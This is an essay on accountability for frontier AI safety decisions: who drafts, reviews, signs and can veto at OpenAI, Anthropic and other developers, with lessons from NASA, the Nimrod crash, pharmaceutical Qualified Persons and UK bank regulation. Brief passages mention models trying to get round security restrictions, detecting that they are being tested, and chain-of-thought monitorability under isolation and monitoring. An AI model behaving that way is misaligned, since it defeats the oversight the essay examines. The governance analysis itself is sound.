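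The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risks.

There are good arguments for that arrangement. Warnings filed with a central risk team can go ignored, and specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed sooner. But each specialist sees only part of the evidence. Jain's position partly addresses that concern, since one executive now receives all three views. However, OpenAI's statement shows only who reports to whom, not that Jain answers for the overall conclusion about a model. Under the published rules, management still makes the release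 decision.

It also matters whom the head of safety reports to. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. If that is right, the safety teams belong to the part of the company that trains the models. That would make the head of safety a poor candidate for the monitoring executive role that the EU Code suggests, though OpenAI could give the role to someone outside that reporting line, such as its chief compliance officer.

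### Three vetoes over a training run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They apply to reinforcement learning runs, which take place well before the release decision.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's procedure starts with a written safety case explaining how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run.

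This rule is stronger than the one for releases, where the SAG only advises. A head of safety who is unconvinced by the evidence does not have to persuade the other two, and the decision is not made by majority vote. The SSC should also have access to the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check whether the contents are true.

At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), and OpenAI intends to make this part of the leader's performance review. The article's examples are the head of research and a research vice president, who are also among the veto-holders. The same person could therefore be accountable for a safety case and help to review it. This is less worrying than if that person could approve the run alone, because two others can still veto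 it, but only those two of the three veto-holders would have no responsibility for the run.

In August 2026, eWeek identified Jakob Pachocki as chief scientist and Glaese as vice president of research. They and Jain, the head of safety, are the most likely holders of the three vetoes, though OpenAI's guidelines assign the vetoes to posts, not named people. If Jain reports to Glaese, as the newsletter's account implies, using the safety veto could mean stopping a project that belongs to Jain's own boss, which would make the veto harder to use.

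It is uncertain how far OpenAI has put all this into practice. The guidelines described what it thought safety cases should involve, and in late September it was still implementing them and expected to revise them. The promise that a leader can veto a run also does not show that any leader has done so.

### A review before each stage

In November, OpenAI extended formal review to a model's whole path from training to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides that path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

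The reviewers judge something different at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well and relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it, so the evidence has to show that the isolation works. Staff then start using the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The model's own behaviour then matters much more, so OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it acts. A public release adds users who are trying to cause harm, so the company runs more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models.

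The invented model's score of six out of twenty would be most useful for the last of these decisions. A reviewer could learn little from it about whether the model might leak the company's source code while helping an employee, which is one risk of internal use.

Reviews at each stage close the gap that a single launch review leaves, but the SAG has a modest role in them. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the SAG *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. The SAG has more authority over a narrower matter, the public disclosure of safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the SAG decides if people disagree.

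These rules probably won't be in one place until OpenAI revises its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promised that revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and said it would cover safeguards in both training and deployment. eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI still relied on the existing framework for Astra's "Critical" rating in September, and it does not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

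The formal rules are spread over at least four documents, and they don't show who made the most important recent judgements. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, TNW noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether the SAG recommended it, whether management agreed at once, or whether the SSC was involved.

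### Google DeepMind and other developers

The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 gave less detail about the people involved. Later versions may exist, since the California law gave several of these companies a reason to revise their frameworks in 2026.

Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company makes a response plan when a model reaches an early-warning level for a dangerous ability. Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council review and approve the plan. Before general release, the "appropriate corporate governance function" must also find the safety case adequate. A council can bring more kinds of expertise to the evidence than one officer can. But the framework's wording leaves Google free to choose which council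 decides, and outsiders can't tell which member would have to answer for a mistake.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Delegation is sensible in a company with many models, but the person who signs may be considerably less senior than an executive officer. At Amazon, if a model exceeds one of the company's capability thresholds, the evaluators report this to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before the go/no-go decision.

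At Meta, "a leadership team" can approve a model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards, but its 2025 framework does not list the team's members. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to appoint a separate risk owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and loss of control. Those appointments would establish who manages each risk, but would leave open who weighs the risks together.

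G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, was unusually clear about who signs off. Its framework set up a Frontier AI Governance Board of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whose job titles involves building or selling a model.

### How twelve companies scored on paper

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

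One criterion was whether a company had a risk committee to advise its management. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. G42, with its four-person board, scored 90%. The companies' frameworks typically scored higher on having clear rules for go/no-go decisions.

These scores are much better evidence of what companies' documents contain than of how companies behave. A company would score zero if it never mentioned its excellent committee in public, and could score highly for describing one that never met. Three of the study's four authors, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, also helped write the risk management framework that calls for named risk owners, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with their view of good practice. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*.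 I would still take the zeros seriously, because a company with a good committee could easily describe it in a paragraph and would have every reason to do so.

The table below shows the main roles that Anthropic and OpenAI assign in their published rules. Where a rule only implies a role, the table gives the most natural reading.

| Decision | Drafts | Reviews | Decides | Can block | Is informed |
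|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Other staff, usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Either of the two | Board, LTBT and at least 200 staff |
| Anthropic, Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Internal experts | Other staff, usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and RSO, with approval from the board and LTBT | Any of the four | At least 200 staff |
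| OpenAI, frontier reinforcement learning run | Training team | Author of the dissent report, then senior leaders | Head of research or a vice president, head of safety and chief scientist | Any of the three | SSC, through access to the safety case |
| OpenAI, release of a model | Staff who test the model | SAG | Management | SSC | No further body named |

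## Choosing the accountable person

Most developers' published rules don't make clear who would have to explain a wrong conclusion about a model's safety. A company can give this responsibility to the chief executive, the head of the team that built the model, a safety officer outside that team, a chief risk officer, or a committee.

The choice is difficult because the people who know a model best usually want to release it, while people with no stake in the launch tend to know less about the model and have less power to stop the release. It also matters whether outsiders can tell who was accountable for a decision. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company can therefore keep the accountable person's name private unless its own rules require it to publish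 the name.

| Choice | Knowledge of the model | Independence from launch pressure | Power to act | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Second-hand | Low | Full | Yes, but a chief executive answers for everything else too |
| Head of research or product | Best | Lowest | Can change the model and stop the team's own work | Seldom |
| Safety officer outside the team | Good, if the testers report to the officer | Depends on the officer's boss, pay and job security | Whatever the rules grant | Yes, if the company publishes the name |
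| Chief risk officer | Often thin on technical matters | Good, with a direct line to the board | Usually advice only | Yes, where the post exists |
| Committee | Broad, but spread among the members | Depends on the members | Anything from advice to approval | Poor |

These are the usual positions at a large company, and some are easier to change than others. A company can give its safety officer more power by rewriting a clause, but it is hard to remove the head of research's stake in whether the research goes ahead.

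### The chief executive

A chief executive who signs off on a model's safety cannot later claim to have lacked the power to stop its release. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the space shuttle Discovery because parts of its fuel tank could shed foam. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them and publicly explained why. The shuttle returned safely, but if it had been lost, it would already have been clear that the decision to launch was his.

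That arrangement worked because two other people had already recorded their own reading of the evidence. A chief executive who has to interpret the evidence alone is in a much worse position. The result for the invented model, which solved six of twenty dangerous tasks, may reach the chief executive as "30%, against a threshold of 50%", without the uncertainty interval that runs up to 52%. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a decision about risk.

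The chief executive should therefore be accountable for any decision to deploy a model against advice, but someone who works more closely with the safety evidence should be accountable for interpreting it.

### Research leaders who answer for their own runs

The people who train a model are closest to the evidence, and OpenAI has made them accountable, at least for reinforcement learning, by tying the performance review of a run's leader to the safety case. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants training teams to advance safety and alignment work themselves. OpenAI is also working on a framework to codify its practices.

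Making the head of research accountable has several advantages. A research head who discovers that a model is exploiting flaws in its training environment can have the environment fixed that week, whereas a safety officer can only ask for a fix. Someone who will have to defend the safety case also has a reason to care about it early, while changes are still easy to make. And where safety belongs to a separate department, researchers can come to see it as that department's problem.

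Schuett assigns responsibility for managing risk in much the same way. At a medium-sized laboratory, the lead researcher on each project would be responsible for its risks, followed by the managers of broader research areas and ultimately one executive, such as the chief scientific officer.

Performance reviews are a weak defence against rare disasters. Suppose a careless safety case leads to a serious incident in one run out of fifty, and a research leader oversees four runs a year. A careless leader will go 12.5 years on average (50 / 4) before an incident, and can get good reviews throughout. In the same reviews, a colleague who spends an extra month on every safety case will only look slow.

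The review would therefore have to grade the reasoning in the safety case, regardless of what happened afterwards, and the grader should not be someone who wanted the run to go ahead. The incentive will also work only if the safety case carries enough weight relative to delivering a stronger model on time. If it makes up 5% of the review, a sensible leader will treat it as a formality.

Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, two critics of the three lines model, who argue that risk-takers in finance have historically had incentives to choose profit when it conflicted with reducing risk. Research leaders may not be motivated by a bonus, but many have spent a year on the AI model and sincerely believe in it, which could bias their reading of an ambiguous result just as much.

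OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against this, such as the dissent report and the two other senior leaders who can veto a run. OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, so at least that decision would not depend on the leader. With these checks, the arrangement is reasonable for managing the risk of a training run. It is much less convincing as a way to decide what the evidence means, because the leader would be judging evidence about their own work.

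### Columbia and Nimrod

NASA and the British military both had to settle this question after fatal accidents, and they settled it differently.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage using a tool based on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller, and managers concluded that the crew was safe. Some engineers wanted images of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers who controlled the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

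Today a NASA official with technical authority belongs to a chain of engineering, safety or medical staff that is separate from project management. The project manager still accepts the risk, but the official must formally agree that it is acceptable, and disagreements go up both chains. The official may also decide whether a project can depart from a technical requirement.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that an officer who should have managed the work had handed almost all of it to an inexperienced colleague.

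The Ministry of Defence responded by creating duty holders, a chain of named commanders that runs from the station commander to the head of the service. Each duty holder answers personally for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Duty holders also order the flying, so this arrangement is closer to OpenAI's choice than to NASA's. The ministry balanced this with a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which is independent of the commanders.

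A duty holder such as a station commander knows the crews who will die if the judgement is wrong. If a research head misjudges how far a model could help someone build a weapon, the victims will probably be strangers, and the benefits of the launch will arrive much sooner and more reliably than the harm.

A developer can divide accountability between two people. The head of research, like a duty holder, can be accountable for managing the risk. Someone independent of the research budget and schedule, like NASA's technical authority, can be accountable for the conclusion drawn from the evidence.

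### One signature on the work of many people

One objection is that nobody can master all the evidence, which covers virology, network security, statistics and the behaviour of a model that may detect that it is being tested. Any officer would lack expertise in most of these subjects.

The pharmaceutical industry has faced this problem for decades. Before a manufacturer in the EU can sell a batch of medicine, a Qualified Person must certify in a register that the batch was made and tested in compliance with the law and the medicine's authorisation. The manufacturer appoints this person, but EU law sets the qualifications, normally a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience.

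EU guidance allows the Qualified Person to rely on colleagues and contractors rather than run every test personally, provided that they have continuing grounds to trust those people, for example from audits. The signature therefore means roughly that the Qualified Person knows who did the work, has checked that their methods are sound, and knows of no reason to hold the batch back.

An accountable person at an AI developer can sign on similar terms. For the invented model, they would need to know who wrote the twenty biology tasks, whether another biologist had checked them, how much effort the testers put into drawing out the model's ability, and why a score of six supports the conclusion. They would not need to be able to write the tasks themselves. If they can't follow the explanation after a fair attempt, they have a reason not to sign, because an argument that a capable outsider to the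 speciality can't follow probably depends more on trust than its writers realise.

A Qualified Person checks a batch against an agreed specification, but there is no agreed specification for a safe AI model. The accountable person therefore has to exercise judgement, more like a clinical safety officer in England's health service.

In England, the makers of health software and the organisations that install it must each appoint a clinical safety officer, who approves the software's safety case. The officer must be a registered clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, with training in risk management. A clinician who approves a safety case negligently may have to answer to a professional regulator that can end their right to practise.

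Registration also protects the officer, because "I could lose my registration if I signed this" is a strong argument to give a boss. AI safety has no equivalent register, so nobody outside the company can strike off a careless officer or support one who refuses to sign. Until such a register exists, the company has to write both the consequences and the protection into the officer's contract.

### What banks learned about personal penalties

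Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, is an ambitious attempt to make named executives answer for decisions inside large companies. Many people had lost patience after the financial crisis because it proved very hard to hold any individual banker responsible. A bank chooses its senior managers, but a regulator must approve them, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

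| Role | Who appoints the holder | What the holder signs | If the holder is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Senior engineering, safety or medical officials outside the project | Agreement that a safety risk is acceptable; departures from technical requirements | No special legal penalty; possible loss of the post and criticism by investigators |
| UK military duty holder | A more senior duty holder or the ministry | Acceptance that risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | Personal legal accountability, with possible discipline or prosecution |
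| EU Qualified Person | The manufacturer, within legal qualifications | A register entry for each batch | Suspension, professional discipline or penalties under national law |
| Clinical safety officer in England | Top management of the software maker or health organisation | The clinical safety case | Possible loss of the right to practise |
| Senior manager of a UK bank | The bank, with a regulator's approval | A statement of responsibilities | A fine or ban; up to seven years in prison for a grossly poor decision that makes the bank fail |

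In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that Abarca had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready. An executive at an AI developer who approves a model because the biology team sent a reassuring email would be making much the same mistake.

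It is harder to establish whether the regime has changed behaviour. The regulator's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that about 95% of the firms surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were reporting on themselves to their own supervisor, and few would have wanted to say that personal accountability had made no difference to them. The regime also started for all banks on the same day, so there were no similar British banks without it for comparison.

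The small number of penalties is also inconclusive, since it could be because managers became more careful or because regulators rarely managed to prove a case. The evidence shows that the regime made it clearer who is accountable for what, but it is too weak to show that banks take fewer bad risks as a result.

The banking regime also partly addresses the reasonable fear that a named person will become a scapegoat. A company could appoint a safety officer, give the officer too few staff, ignore the officer's warnings and then blame the officer after a disaster. Under the banking rules, the regulator can't penalize a manager just for being in charge when something goes wrong. It has to show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. (Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but reversed this in May 2016, two months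 after the regime began.) The bank was also penalized in Abarca's case, as TSB had to pay £48.65 million before he was fined.

An AI developer can adopt the same standard and keep a written record of refused requests. If the officer asks for two more weeks or another hundred test tasks and the chief executive refuses, the record should name the chief executive as the person who refused. Such records would make it hard to scapegoat the officer.

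Heavy penalties for honest mistakes would also do harm, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Campos and colleagues recommend aviation's "just culture", in which staff can report problems without retaliation. A developer should punish an officer for concealing evidence or signing without reading it. An officer who reasoned carefully but was wrong should have to explain the reasoning, and the company should welcome the explanation.

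### A safety officer, a chief risk officer or a committee

Governance researchers generally want several people in defined roles. In the proposal by Campos and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, a senior manager personally owns each major risk. A register lists the owner's name, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the indicators to watch and a response plan. A chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process but must not own any risks, because people who make a decision are poorly positioned to criticise it. Schuett also proposes making the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the process, with reporting lines to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

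Both proposals are sensible, but someone can be accountable for the process without being accountable for the conclusion. A chief risk officer could truthfully report that the invented model had gone through every step on time, that each risk had an owner and that the register was complete. That report would not commit the officer to the view that six out of twenty was good enough.

If a developer is large enough to have both a chief risk officer and a separate safety officer, it is better for the safety officer to sign the conclusion about the safety evidence, because the chief risk officer is then free to challenge it. A chief risk officer who signed the conclusion would have to defend it, which Campos and colleagues want to avoid, and would often lack the technical knowledge to do so. Arndorfer and Minto found that risk staff in finance frequently had too little expertise to challenge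 the business and were too close to the people making the profits.

One difficulty is where to find the officer. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies should arguably avoid giving them the job of challenging the first line. A good alignment researcher may also see the role as an interruption to research. But these are reasons for a written duty and proper training rather than for looking elsewhere, because at most AI developers the people who understand the evidence and don't need the launch are in those teams.

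*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of their study of twelve companies, found that few companies had described anything like an executive risk officer. Eight scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the study could not determine whether that officer makes decisions or advises and challenges the people who do. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and no company had a central team coordinating all its work on AI risk.

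Stelling and colleagues stress that these scores measure documents, but the scores suggest that many of the practices needed for better governance already exist. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would have earned only 39%. The researchers think this may be because risk officers and board committees have a long history in other industries, while some methods for measuring AI risk do not exist yet.

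A title alone does little to make a safety officer independent. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. This fits the newsletter account that OpenAI's safety staff now report through research. These posts also don't always last. According to Goryachev (2026), Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team only about five months before its disputed break-up. Someone who may be gone in five months cannot credibly answer for a model that the public will use for longer.

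Dismissal is the more serious threat. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work as they used to, and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They also denied being the source of a press leak. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, and it does not establish that OpenAI fired anyone for raising a safety concern. But an officer who has to tell powerful colleagues that a model isn't ready needs to know beforehand what they can and cannot be fired for.

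A committee is harder to intimidate than a single officer and can bring together a virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for challenging management, whose members can make decisions without the group. Committees are also harder to hold accountable, because each of seven members can assume that another has checked the uncertainty interval. Schuett describes this kind of gap, in which two teams each wrongly believe that the other is dealing with a risk. A committee is therefore better suited to advising the accountable person than to replacing them. A company that insists on collective decisions should at least have the chair sign in their own name and record who disagreed.

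### Why company shares are a problem

Many employees of AI companies receive a large part of their pay in shares, which gives a safety officer who owns them a financial stake in the launch decision. If the officer holds shares worth $20 million and delaying a model would reduce their value by 2%, the officer would lose $400,000 by delaying it.

Owning shares gives the officer too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, although defenders of share ownership argue that the risk of ruining the company is reason enough. If the release carries a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless, the officer's expected loss from approving it is $2,000. On financial grounds alone, the officer should refuse only if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, which is far more than the public should have to accept from a single release.

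Most safety officers surely don't make this calculation, and many would give up the $400,000 without hesitation. But it is unwise to rely on that when the evidence is ambiguous and an officer could honestly come to believe either conclusion. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, has recommended since 2009 that banks pay their risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee.

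Paying the accountable person in cash instead of shares avoids the problem, but the company has to offer enough to attract people who could earn a fortune in shares elsewhere. It may also lose good internal candidates who already own a lot of shares. Anthropic has appointed two co-founders in succession as Responsible Scaling Officer, and co-founders normally have large stakes. They also have the advantages of being hard to fire and having standing in the company that a newcomer would lack, but a secure contract can give someone without shares some of the same protection.

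### A model role description

The accountable person also needs enough time for the job. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. On leaving, he complained that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

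The accountable person now has to review training runs and internal deployments as well as launches. If a developer makes ten go/no-go decisions a year and each takes this person ten working days, the decisions take 100 days. Three general risk reports at ten days each add 30 days, and spending one day a week on incidents and monitoring for 44 weeks adds another 44. The total is 174 days out of about 220, or 79% of a working year. Developers can substitute their own numbers, but at a busy company the accountable person will rarely have time to be chief scientist as well.

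The following terms would suit a large developer. The figures are starting points for a board to adjust.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The safety officer answers for the company's overall conclusion about the risk of each model, at every go/no-go decision. Research and product executives continue to own the risks and answer for managing them. |
| Appointment | The board appoints the officer, after independent directors have interviewed the candidates. The chief executive may propose candidates. The company publishes the officer's name. |
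| Experience | The officer can question technical specialists competently and has handled at least one serious safety decision. In the previous year, the officer has not led the training or sale of a model that they would have to judge. |
| Reporting line | The officer reports to the chief executive for daily business and to a board committee on safety conclusions, and meets that committee without management at least four times a year. |
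| Term | Three years, renewable once. |
| Dismissal | Only the board can dismiss the officer, for reasons listed in the contract, such as concealing evidence, serious neglect or lasting incapacity. The officer can reply to the full board first. An unwelcome conclusion is never a reason. If the company abolishes the post or dismisses the officer for any other reason, it pays the rest of the term. |
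| Pay | A fixed cash salary set by the board's pay committee, with no shares, options or bonus linked to launches or revenue. The officer sells existing shares before starting. If that is impossible, the company replaces them with a fixed cash sum. |
| Deferred pay | The company holds back 20% of salary for three years and can keep it if the officer concealed evidence or signed without reading it. An honest mistake does not count. |
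| Deputy | The board appoints a deputy on the same terms, with the same access to evidence. The deputy signs when the officer is away or has a conflict of interest. If neither is available, the decision waits. |
| Working time | At least 80% of a full-time post, with no second job in research, product or sales. The officer tells the board if the workload exceeds the time available. |
| Signature | For each decision, the officer signs a statement of the conclusion, the main evidence for it, what evidence is missing, whose work the officer relied on and what would change the conclusion. |
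| Refused requests | The officer records every refusal of time, staff, computing power or access, with the name of the person who refused. |
| After an error | The officer explains the original reasoning to the board in writing within 30 days. The board then decides whether the officer took reasonable steps with the information and resources available at the time. |

A developer with forty employees could hardly afford a full-time officer and a deputy. It could appoint one person for half the week and share a deputy with another small company under a confidentiality agreement. It could keep the rules on dismissal and pay unchanged, because they add little expense and restrict the company only when someone wants to break them.

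## Choosing the reviewers and keeping them independent

A safety officer who signs a conclusion about a model relies largely on other people's work, so the officer needs reviewers. The developer has to decide how many to use, what they should know, which teams they should come from and who may remove them. If a model might help someone kill a great many people, at least one reviewer should come from outside the company. Safety engineers would demand roughly the same for any other technology that dangerous. However, the Nimrod accident shows that an outside reviewer can approve work without reading it.

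### Another person, department or organisation

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, requires an independent assessment and defines three degrees of independence. An independent person did not do the work and is not directly responsible for it, but may work in the same department as those who did. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources. The degree a company needs depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

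| Likely harm from a failure | Another person | Another department | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Enough | Not required | Not required |
| One death, or serious permanent injuries | Enough for a familiar design | Needed for a new or complex one | Not required |
| Several deaths | Not enough | Enough for a familiar design | Needed for a new or complex one |
| Very many deaths | Not enough | Not enough | Required |

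A frontier AI model is complex, the technology is new, and its developers have little experience with anything similar. A developer that followed the standard would therefore need an outside organisation even for a risk of several deaths.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is less strict. At its highest risk level, the assessor can work for the same company as the department that did the work, but must be independent of that department in management, resources and authority over release. IEC 61508 also lets a company use its own assessment unit as the "independent organisation" if the unit's management and resources are separate enough.

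An AI developer has a weak case for using that exception to rely on its internal safety team if most of its staff own shares and everyone's prospects depend on the same few launches. Neither standard was designed for general-purpose AI, but any reasonable reading would put a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in the bottom row of the table.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that the developer write the safety case, an independent third party review it, and the decision-makers receive both the case and the review. Outside reviews are starting to happen. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, examined OpenAI's evidence on whether a training mistake had made its models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and invited other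 developers to send similar documents.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of four outside groups to work within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's agreements with the four groups fell short of that pledge.

Most reviewers will still be employees. Their independence can be checked by finding the lowest-ranking manager on the organisation chart who oversees both the reviewer and the person who prepared the evidence. If that manager is the head of research, then the head of research can settle any dispute between them, whatever their departments are called. For the most serious risks, the two should have no manager in common below the chief executive.

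### What bank regulators mean by effective challenge

Independence alone does not make a reviewer useful. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the statistical models that banks use, for example to estimate losses on loans. It calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

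Effective challenge requires both the expertise to notice gaps in a test and the authority to get it repeated. In the hypothetical case of the model that solved six of twenty dangerous biology tasks, a junior biologist from another department may notice that none of the tasks concerns making or delivering a weapon, but may be unable to get the test repeated. A vice president could get it repeated that afternoon but might never notice the gap.

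Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the guidance replaced a 2011 version that banks had relied on heavily. The 2011 text said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are worth keeping as a criterion, because a reviewer with no stake in the launch may also have nothing to gain from finding a fault. A developer should judge its reviewers on the quality of the problems they find and never on how quickly they finish.

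AI developers can borrow the idea, but the guidance doesn't bind them. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and regulators will not criticise even a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC, another of the regulators, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they plan to ask for information on how banks use such AI.

The guidance generally expects banks to validate a model before using it, but accepts that a bank may need to use one sooner for urgent business reasons. In that case, the bank should consider controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use. AI developers should be more careful with this exception. A bank can stop using a bad credit model and absorb the losses, but a developer that withdraws an AI model can't take back instructions the model has already given to someone building a weapon.

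### How Nimrod's independent adviser came to approve the safety case

The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case with an outside reviewer. BAE Systems, the aerospace company, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Formally, this arrangement had the highest degree of independence.

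The fire began shortly after the aircraft refuelled in the air. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how fuel touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach. The safety case was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

In the official review, Haddon-Cave found that the people writing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. Writing the case therefore became a matter of paperwork. Someone who is already sure that an aircraft is safe sees an unexplained hazard as paperwork to complete rather than a possible danger.

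BAE Systems had left 40% of the Nimrod hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work properly. The project team later rated H73 as tolerable, which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

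QinetiQ was well placed to catch this. Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to a crucial handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. It then supported the sign-off without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* recounts that the officer who signed the case had also failed to check it carefully.

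The same article compares the Nimrod case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused a food poisoning outbreak. According to the plan, the butcher cooled meat at physically impossible speeds. Inspectors visited the business and missed the error, although they needed no secret information to find it.

*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted with approval that the ministry accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, including those for duty holders and a new approach to safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the review's principles for a better safety case, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" matters for AI developers that might be tempted to hire consultants, because if consultants write the case, the people who run the system have less need to think about its dangers.

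An AI developer's safety case could go wrong in similar ways, and a reader can look for the signs below without being an expert in the model.

| What went wrong with Nimrod | A similar sign in an AI review | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| People assumed the aircraft was safe | The case leans on the fact that earlier models did no serious harm | A list of results that would have changed the conclusion |
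| Many hazards were still open | Comments end with "further work needed" | The number of open problems at signing, and who accepted each one |
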